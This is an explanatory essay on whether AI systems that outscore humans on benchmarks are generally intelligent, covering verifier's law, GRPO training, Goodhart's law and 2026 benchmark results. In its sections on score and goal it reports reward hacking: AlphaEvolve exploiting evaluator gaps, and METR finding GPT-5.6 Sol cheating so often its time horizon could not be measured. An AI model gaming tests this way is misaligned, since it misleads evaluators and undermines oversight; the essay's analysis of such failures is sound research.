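# Why AI systems that beat humans on measurable objectives may still fall short of general intelligence

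## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outscore people on many tests, and some researchers and executives take this as a sign that machines have reached general intelligence or soon will. General intelligence is the ability to succeed at or learn a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared the learner for. A machine with that ability at about the human level or above would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Other researchers reply that systems built to score well remain narrow, meaning that they are competent at a limited set of tasks and their ability does not carry over to others.

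A measurable objective is a goal with an agreed way to measure success as a number, such as counting games won or problems solved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A system is superhuman at a task when it does better than a stated group of humans, and the choice of group matters. A hobbyist can write a chess program that beats the median adult, but it took researchers decades to build one that beat the world champion. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all define AGI by comparing machines with humans, and that a reader could take this to mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average over everyone.

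### The argument from scores, and the reply

People who think that high scores lead to general intelligence seldom write out every step. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. If people can score a task, engineers can optimise for it. They build a system, measure it, change it and keep the changes that raise the score.
2. With enough computing power, data and attempts, a system that engineers optimise in this way overtakes the best humans.
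3. So AI is superhuman at every measurable objective, or soon will be.
4. A system that is superhuman at everything people can score is generally intelligent.
5. So AI is generally intelligent, or soon will be.

AI's record gives the early steps of the argument some support. The essay *The Second Half* lists wins over world champions at chess and Go, scores above most humans' on the SAT and the bar exam, and gold medals at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. For the step from scores to intelligence, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a thought experiment from a friend of its author. The friend argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman if they had seen them, and that people now hold back only because they keep changing the standard.

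The reply also has five steps:

1. A score records how a system did on the tasks in the test.
2. A system can do well on those tasks because it has an ability that carries over to other tasks, or because its makers prepared it for tasks of just that kind.
3. So a high score, or a long list of high scores, does not by itself show how the system will do on tasks that nobody prepared it for.
4. General intelligence includes success on such tasks.
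5. So a system built by optimising scores may be narrow, however high it scores.

*AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay written against a claim in the journal *Nature*, argues that beating humans on a benchmark called "Reading Comprehension" or "Visual Commonsense Reasoning" does not show that a system is better than they are at reading or common sense. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a benchmark meant to capture what AI still could not do, and denies that scores on it show a path towards AGI. Fletcher and Khan trace the idea of preparation to the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that developers can "buy" performance on a task with large amounts of made-to-order data, and that such performance reveals little about how well a system generalises.

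The reply shows only that a system that beats humans on measurable objectives may be narrow, which is less than some of its supporters want. To conclude that the system is narrow, a critic needs the further premise that optimising for a score produces skill at the scored task and little else. That premise is an empirical claim about transfer (improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another), so experiments could support it or count against it. The argument from scores also has an unproved premise, that nothing important about intelligence lies outside what people can score.

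Because of this, a single result rarely changes either side's mind. In the Turing test, a judge holds text conversations and tries to tell a machine from a person. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, researchers for decades regarded a pass as a strong indicator of AGI. Then people talked for five minutes each with a human and with OpenAI's model GPT-4.5, and picked the machine as the human 73 percent of the time. One can argue that critics raised the standard afterwards, or that five minutes of chat was always a poor sample of what a mind can do and nobody had noticed because no machine had passed.

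### A winner for each task, or one winner for all tasks

There is also a logical gap in the argument from scores. Its claim that "AI is superhuman at every measurable objective" is about a whole field, with all the systems in it. Its claim about "a system that is superhuman at everything" is about one machine. The slogan that AI beats humans on any measurable objective can mean either of these:

- **Separate winners.** For each objective, somebody can build some system that beats humans at it.
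- **Single winner.** One system beats humans at all objectives, including those that people choose after its training has ended.

The two readings differ in the order of their quantifiers. Let $W(s,o)$ mean that system $s$ beats the human comparison group at objective $o$. The separate-winners reading is $\forall o\,\exists s\,W(s,o)$, meaning that every objective has some system that wins at it. The single-winner reading is $\exists s\,\forall o\,W(s,o)$, meaning that one system wins at every objective. The single-winner reading implies the separate-winners reading, but the converse fails, and two famous game engines provide a counterexample.

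IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. If chess and Go were the only objectives, the separate-winners reading would be true, because each game has a machine that beats the best humans. The single-winner reading would be false, because Deep Blue could not play Go and AlphaGo did not play chess. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that Deep Blue could not even play checkers, a simpler game than chess.

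The single-winner reading has to include objectives that people choose after training. Otherwise, a box of specialized engines could satisfy it. Such a box might hold Deep Blue and AlphaGo, with a switch that sends chess positions to one and Go positions to the other. With enough engines it would win at a great many things, but only at tasks that its builders had foreseen and supplied an engine for. A sealed box with only these two engines could not play checkers. Under the separate-winners reading, by contrast, engineers can build each system for an objective they already know.

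The argument from scores needs one system that beats the best humans at everything, but most of the famous victories are evidence of separate systems that each win at something different. This weakens the argument, but it does not show that current systems lack general intelligence, because a system that won at everything would be far more than generally intelligent. No person beats the best humans at everything. *If Anyone Builds It* also observes that people lose to chess programs and are still much more general than Deep Blue. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats level of skill and generality as two separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate and yet general. So a machine could be generally intelligent while losing to experts at most of what it tries. Defining and measuring generality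 is harder, and researchers have proposed several competing formal definitions.

### From game engines to language models

The machines have changed since Deep Blue in a way that affects which reading is more plausible. Deep Blue relied on search. It examined enormous numbers of possible continuations and picked the move that led to the best positions. Its chess knowledge was of no use for anything else. AlphaGo relied much more on learning, and its method also worked on other games. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that a variant of the AlphaGo algorithm broke previous records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games.

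DeepMind used the same method for Go and chess but trained a separate network for each game, and learning Go did not make a network any better at chess. A general method makes it easier for engineers to build a winning system for each game, which is a big step, but they still need to know the game in advance.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, and its behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. It uses the same weights whether a user asks for a translation, a tax calculation or a computer program. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers predicting the next word a special task because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the models of the time could already do things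 their makers had not directly trained them to do. If they are right, the single-winner reading at least has a candidate, which it never had in the days of Deep Blue, although a model that can attempt every task won't necessarily win at all of them.

### Training, rewards, tests and harnesses

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs do better by some measure. For language models it usually has three stages, which Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* lists as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and alignment. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same process on text that consists of good answers to requests. Alignment makes the model more helpful and better behaved, typically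 through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, each attempt the model makes earns a reward, and the software changes the weights to make attempts with higher reward more likely.

The phrase "anything people can score" covers both tasks with a correct answer and tasks whose quality has to be judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives an example of each. When a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, a few lines of code compare its answer with the stored answer, 77, and return a reward of 1 if they match. A request to explain opportunity cost has no definitive correct answer, so somebody has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate, complete and helpful. In practice, a second model trained on human preferences supplies this reward, which is an estimate of what people would like.

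Testing a model on questions from its training data is a poor way to find out what it can do, because it may have stored the answers without being able to work them out. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, a set of tasks that they keep from the model until it is tested. *The IQ Test That AI Can’t Pass* (2024) describes a 2023 contest in which the organisers ran every entry on abstract puzzles that the entrants had never seen. The best entry scored 30 percent, and later systems have scored far higher. If test questions or answers leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination, the score loses much of its meaning.

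A held-out test guards against memorising but does much less to detect narrowness, because the held-out tasks are normally of the same kind as the training tasks. A chess engine would pass a test on a thousand positions that have never occurred in any game, even though it can only play chess.

Finally, people always test a model inside a harness, the software that controls what input the model receives, what information it retains and what it can use. The harness can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, with a harness that let it keep its reasoning between moves. It scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard harness, which discards that reasoning after every move. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains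 that the model was the same in both runs.

Harnesses also make it unclear what counts as "one system". Current language models can call other programs for tasks they do poorly, and a model that calls a chess engine will play superb chess. Whether that counts seems to depend on who chose the tool. If engineers connected the engine beforehand because they expected chess, the result is the sealed box again. If the model encountered a game its makers had not foreseen, and found or wrote a program to play it, then the model and its harness together meet the single-winner reading, at least for that game.

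### The "AGI era" of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with a welcome to the "AGI era". *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." Brockman replied there that the AGI era was beginning, whether one dated it to "this model, the last one, or the next one" (ASCII.jp, 2026, *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も*).

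Neither statement came with a test. Brockman could hardly have used one, since a definite threshold would have separated the three models he grouped together. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials that Astra meets this definition. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

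Huang had made similar statements before. On an earnings call on 26 August, he said that AGI already existed "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*. A different system could succeed at each of those tasks, so this remark claims much less than the September post. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his commercial interest, which is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it does not make him wrong.

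In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining an AGI as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang how far off that was. Huang replied that he thought it was already here. *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that he then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last, and put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

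## Why does a measurable score make a task winnable for AI?

The argument from scores starts with the claim that engineers can optimise for any task that people can score. This claim is strongest when a computer can check the results. A task is verifiable if people or software can check a solution quickly, cheaply and reliably, but many measurable objectives don't meet that standard. For example, researchers broadly agree on how to measure a diet's effect on lifespan, but one measurement takes decades. So even if AI won at every verifiable task, it might not win at every task with a score.

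### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei named the claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He starts by noting that many tasks are much harder to do than to check. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in, but a finished one is trivial to check. Other tasks lack this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. People can sometimes make checking trivial by preparing in advance an answer key for a competition mathematics problem or a thorough set of test cases for some programming problems.

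Verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. **Speed.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale.** Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
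4. **Low noise.** The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. **Continuous reward.** The check can rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better, where a simpler check would only sort them into right and wrong.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*, where he asks how far an AI system can practise a task. The system must be able to start the task afresh and make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to reward each attempt. The first condition is not on Wei's list, and it excludes some tasks whose results are easy to check. For example, a company knows at once whether it has won a contract, but it cannot repeat the same negotiation ten thousand times.

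Verifier's law combines a prediction with the observation that most benchmarks proposed in AI have been easy to verify and that AI systems had solved most of them by 2025. This record is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that fails any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, and it provides little evidence about how AI would have done on them. There is also no unit of verifiability, so "proportional" in Wei's statement of the law is figurative.

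The prediction is that AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions "in the next few years". This is specific enough to be proved wrong, although a defender could always claim that an unsolved problem is not solvable. The prediction does not cover problems that meet only some of the conditions, such as finding the factors of a number of about 600 digits made by multiplying two large primes. A laptop can check a proposed factor almost instantly, everyone agrees on what counts as correct, and a solution is known to exist. But no known method can find the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Easy checking is not enough here because the task lacks a continuous reward, so a near miss gives no hint about where to look next.

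Karpathy later added that a model's ability at a task also depends on whether AI companies emphasised that task in training, according to a summary of an interview with him that MarketNews reposted. Models may therefore lag behind on a perfectly checkable task that no company cared about. Karpathy uses this, together with verifiability, to explain why current systems are jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that seem no harder.

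### A training step, worked through

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies these ideas to language models. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) describes it as the major new stage that AI companies added that year to the older recipe of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and learning from human preferences. He counts OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first model to demonstrate it. The reward is usually 1 for a response with the correct answer and 0 for any other, as in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

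A widely used method for turning such rewards into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One step goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** The training software gives the model a question and collects a group of $G$ separate attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random.
2. **Check.** A program checks each attempt $i$ and assigns it a reward $r_i$.
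3. **Compare.** The software works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group as a whole. This number is the attempt's advantage.
4. **Update.** The software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the advantage as

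$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

Suppose the question is again the sum of the primes below 20, and two of eight attempts reach the correct answer, 77. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct attempt scores 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it, so the variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$ and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. The two correct attempts get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and the six wrong ones get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65,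 so a correct attempt changes the weights more when correct attempts are rare.

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. An attempt that reached 77 through a lucky mistake is reinforced as strongly as one with flawless arithmetic, so training relies on sound reasoning producing right answers more often over many questions. This seems to work fairly well. Karpathy reports that models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back over their work. He adds that engineers could hardly have taught this by example, because nobody knew what the best reasoning looks like for a language model. To keep a single group from changing the model too much, GRPO also limits the size of each update and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, penalises drift from a frozen copy of the starting model.

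Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight succeed, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. In both cases the model learns nothing from the rewards for that question. *Small Search Agents* points out that only differences within the group drive the update, however many attempts were wrong. *VERPO* (2026) uses a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. This variant also gives no signal when all the rewards are equal.

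Engineers therefore can't optimise everything they can score. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92 percent of the time ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$), and most of the computing power will be wasted. If it never solves the problem, this kind of training can't begin. The model needs some initial ability for RL to build on, which it gets mainly from pre-training. Engineers can help by choosing easier versions of the task or giving partial credit, but they have to find the easier versions first.

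Karpathy says that the earlier stages of supervised fine-tuning and learning from human preferences were relatively short, whereas verifiable rewards let companies keep optimising for much longer. In his account, this longer training added so much ability per dollar that it took up computing power meant for pre-training, and it produced most of the progress of 2025. It also made him stop trusting benchmarks, because a benchmark is nearly always a verifiable task and companies can build training tasks very close to it. He asks what it would look like to beat every benchmark and still not have AGI. The answer depends on how far skill from these training tasks carries over to others.

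### Guess and check on a single problem

Sometimes a skill doesn't need to carry over to other problems. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, looks for the best answer it can find to one problem at a time (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program, which may be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the programs it has collected, along with their scores, and asks for a change that might score better. It then runs the changed program through the evaluator, adds the result to the collection and repeats the process. The programs in the collection improve while the language model's weights stay the same.

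One problem that meets all five of Wei's conditions is his example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A computer can quickly check whether the small hexagons fit without overlapping, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer, so a search can improve its answer in small steps.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and the team says nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years.

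AlphaEvolve can succeed by doing well only on the problem it is given, which would count as failure in ordinary machine learning. A program that packs exactly 11 hexagons and is useless for 12 is a fine result if the question was about 11. Wei calls this "train=test". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in "search mode", where each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single call to the language model can set off a low-compute search through millions of candidates, and the programs may become unreadable without making the objects they find any worse.

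The team also tried a generalizer mode, in which AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves a problem at every size. They found this harder, but it produced some of their most exciting results, including a construction that inspired a new paper by one of the team, the mathematician Terence Tao. So the method can produce general solutions when the user asks for them and scores them across many sizes, but each solution is general only within its own problem.

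AlphaEvolve falls between separate winners and a single winner. Unlike a fixed set of game engines, it can take on problems its builders never thought of, because users choose them after the language model has been trained. In that respect it is closer to a single winner than Deep Blue was. But somebody has to write an evaluator for each new problem, and a run normally produces an answer without making the system better at the next problem. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the need for evaluators as a formula, in which the science that such systems can reach is a subset of the domains that have evaluators. Novikov and colleagues say much the same, and put tasks that need manual experiments out of scope.

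Writing the evaluator can take hours or many months. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours on average to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues probably needed less time because most of their 67 problems were already questions about how large or small some number could be, so the mathematicians who first posed them had done much of the work of defining a score.

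Even there, AlphaEvolve's results depended on the choice of score. One problem asked for cylinders that all touch one another. The evaluator could have counted the touching pairs, but a score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful, because it also rewarded arrangements that came closer to touching. Hints helped too, and in one case AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as users told it that better ones existed. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the tool excels at results within reach of current mathematics that nobody had found the time for, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new idea. Their conclusion is about AlphaEvolve in 2025 and may not apply to other systems.

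### Tasks that are hard to check

People often speak of "hard-to-verify tasks" as if they all had the same problem, but a check can fail in quite different ways:

- **It is slow.** The diet needs years of follow-up, so a system gets very few attempts.
- **It is costly.** A chemistry experiment may give a clear answer within a day and still use up materials and a technician's time on every attempt.
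- **People disagree about the result.** Two good editors may rank the same essays differently, and neither has made a mistake.
- **The goal is unclear.** A manager who asks for a "better" reporting system may not know what would satisfy her until she sees it.

The essay *benchmarking real work* calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to verify.

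When checks are expensive, a company with enough money can still buy more of them, but hiring more editors to judge the essays would only produce more disagreement. However, *LLM verification* (2025) argues that verification takes few resources where human judgment determines the right answer, and many where the answer depends on the outside world. On that view the essays are the easier case, because a language model can learn to predict what readers will like but cannot find out the results of a ten-year trial by predicting them.

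Engineers can easily score an essay, but they can't be sure how far to trust the score. A trial would give them a score they could trust, but they can't get enough of those scores.

By 2026, developers had two main ways to score work that has no answer key. One was the learned reward, which comes from a model trained on human preferences. The other was the rubric, a checklist for one task, on which a language model marks the items that an answer satisfies. For a medical question, the items might include mentioning the warning signs of an emergency and giving a safe dose. The marks add up to a reward, and training then works the same way as it does for prime numbers. *Writing-Zero* (2025) uses this kind of group comparison to train models on writing. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as the simplicity of a program.

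These methods extend RL to many new tasks because training needs only a number for each attempt. They supply the speed, scale and continuous reward among Wei's conditions. They help much less with objective truth and low noise, since a grader can be wrong and will repeat the same error on every answer of the same kind.

An AI system's success can depend heavily on its checker, as Google DeepMind's mathematics system Aletheia shows. One component proposes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the checker accepts the result or the system runs out of attempts. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that Aletheia reached 95.1 percent accuracy on 30 difficult olympiad-level problems. When the team ran it on 700 open problems in December 2025, only 6.5 percent of its answers were useful. Open problems are much harder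 than olympiad problems, so the checker does not fully explain the drop. But an AI checker can accept faulty proofs that a formal proof checker would reject.

Tasks that are hard to verify may also not stay that way. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models spanning three years to reproduce the same piece of research. Progress looked sudden when results were judged only by whether they were useful, although finer measurements showed it was steady. The earliest models got so little right that a researcher could hardly have built a useful check for their work, and might have concluded that the task couldn't be verified. This is only one task, but it is a reason to be cautious about declaring any kind of work out of AI's reach.

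### When the score parts from the goal

Even a fast, easy check may measure something slightly different from what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen without anyone cheating.

Suppose each attempt has a true quality $Q$, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its score is $S = Q + E$, where $E$ is independent random noise that follows the same bell curve. Engineers generate 1,000 attempts and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, because it adds two independent quantities of equal spread, so the winning score averages about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Quality and noise contribute equally to the score, so on average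 half of the winning score is luck, and the winner's true quality is only about 2.3.

Selection still helps, since a quality of 2.3 is far above average. But the score is twice the quality, and the absolute gap between them widens as the engineers search harder. A loophole in the check makes the problem worse. Suppose that one attempt in 200 exploits a loophole and scores 10 regardless of its quality, and that such attempts are of average quality.

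| Attempts | Winning score, no loophole | True quality, no loophole | True quality, with loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

If we pick the highest-scoring of ten attempts, the loophole hardly matters, because probably none of them will use it. Among 1,000 attempts, at least one almost certainly will, and we will pick it because it scores highest. Its score will be much higher than the best of the ten, but the work will be worse. RL can have the same problem because it also makes high-scoring attempts more likely, though it does not simply pick the best of 1,000.

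Karpathy's description of verifiable rewards as "non-gameable" is fair when the check compares an answer with a stored one, such as 77, but a more complicated check leaves more room for error. Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon" even in pure mathematics. For example, when a condition had to hold everywhere but their evaluator tested it only at selected points, AlphaEvolve could exploit the gap and score well without a genuine solution.

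The same problem affects tests of finished models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 50 percent time horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

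In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. By cheating, METR means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the test or by using methods that the task does not allow. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
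|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Its usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures has the best justification, since a model that cheats has not done the task, but it may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

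METR instead had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol by other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and by the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

Better detection of cheating would narrow the range, but it would not change which tasks are in the test. *benchmarking real work* argues that existing evaluations of this type include too few fuzzy tasks, which make up a larger share of long software projects than of the tests. If so, even an accurate time horizon of 11 hours would apply only to tasks that someone had made easy to score.

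## Is every task with a score now superhuman?

The argument from scores needs AI to overtake the best humans, and in chess it clearly has. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against other rated players. An average serious player has a rating of about 1500, the best human about 2840 and the best programs about 3700. A player who is $d$ points weaker than an opponent can expect to score, per game,

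$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}},$$

with a win worth 1 point and a draw worth half. For the best human against the best program, $d$ is about 860 and $E$ about 0.007, which amounts to one draw in 70 games and no wins. Programs and people rarely play in the same events, so the gap is approximate, but no plausible correction would close it. In 1997 things were less clear. Deep Blue's estimated rating was about 2850, roughly level with the best human players.

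It is less clear whether AI is superhuman at radiology. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University compared CheXNet, a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, with four radiologists. It did better than three of them and worse than the fourth. Far less than one percent of people are radiologists, so CheXNet could beat almost everyone alive. It also beat the typical radiologist in the study but not the best one, so two people could accept the results and still disagree about whether it was superhuman. The sample was also small, and a larger group would probably have included more people who could beat it.

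The answer can also depend on how much computation the model may use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Opus 4.5 the test it uses to hire engineers. The model beat every candidate who had ever taken the test within its two-hour limit by exploring several solutions in parallel and keeping the best. Without that, it only tied with the strongest candidate. The candidates were presumably good engineers, but not necessarily the best in the world.

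In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where the average paid online worker gets about 64 percent. It tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later verified a score of 98 percent at 52 cents per puzzle, so cost no longer looks like a good reason to withhold the word "superhuman" on this benchmark.

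Some tasks have no single natural score. A program might be better than any fundraiser at getting strangers to give $5, but worse at getting smokers to quit than most smokers' friends are. Both are measurable kinds of persuasion, so whether AI is "superhuman at persuasion" depends on which one we measure.

### When people write the answer key

Chess programs can play one another, so their ratings can keep rising after they have passed every human. Most fields have no comparable way to measure performance above the human level. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines researchers testing chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked well from 1970 until the late 1990s. After that, the grandmasters would have marked some of the programs' best moves as mistakes.

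Many tests of medical and scientific knowledge have the same weakness, because experts write or approve the answers. If the experts' key is wrong about five of 100 scans, a program that diagnoses every patient correctly will score 95, which is worse than the 100 scored by a program that matches all the experts' answers, mistakes included. The CheXNet study had this problem too, because it measured each reader by agreement with the other readers. A program that detected what all four radiologists had missed would have lost marks for it.

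Manheim gives the example of a cancer that no human can see on a scan. If an AI system reports it, the report counts as a false alarm unless someone checks a year later which patients fell ill. Evaluators can therefore sometimes replace a human answer key with real outcomes, but this takes time and effort. Mathematics is easier, since people can check a proof that they could never have found.

Even a test with a perfect answer key can't measure differences in ability between those who get full marks. If the best students and the best models all score 100 percent in a contest, the models might be slightly better than the students or far better, and we can't tell which from the scores.

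### Scores in the autumn of 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 are saturated or nearly so, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out the rule behind a coloured grid pattern from a few examples. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives scores above 90 percent on both tests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

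Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. Its organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. *全球最强 AI 模型*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 10 November 2026.

Two of the other tests involve work on a computer. In OSWorld 2.0, models use ordinary programs through the screen. The software company Vellum reports a strict score on it, which gives no credit for partly finished jobs. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, models carry out tasks by typing commands. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as 66 tasks, each graded pass or fail. Fable 5.2's results on Terminal-Bench and on a newer version of OSWorld are Anthropic's figures, relayed in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

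GDPx is the hardest test in the table. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) describe it as a benchmark for the most valuable kinds of work, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software. SemiAnalysis, their chip and AI industry analysis firm, built it with 14 specialised data companies. Finally, in RoboDojo, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) compares three models' scores on it.

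| Benchmark | High score | System and date | Human score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | — | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 65% for specialists, on the full GPQA set | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 60% for the average test-taker | OpenAI |
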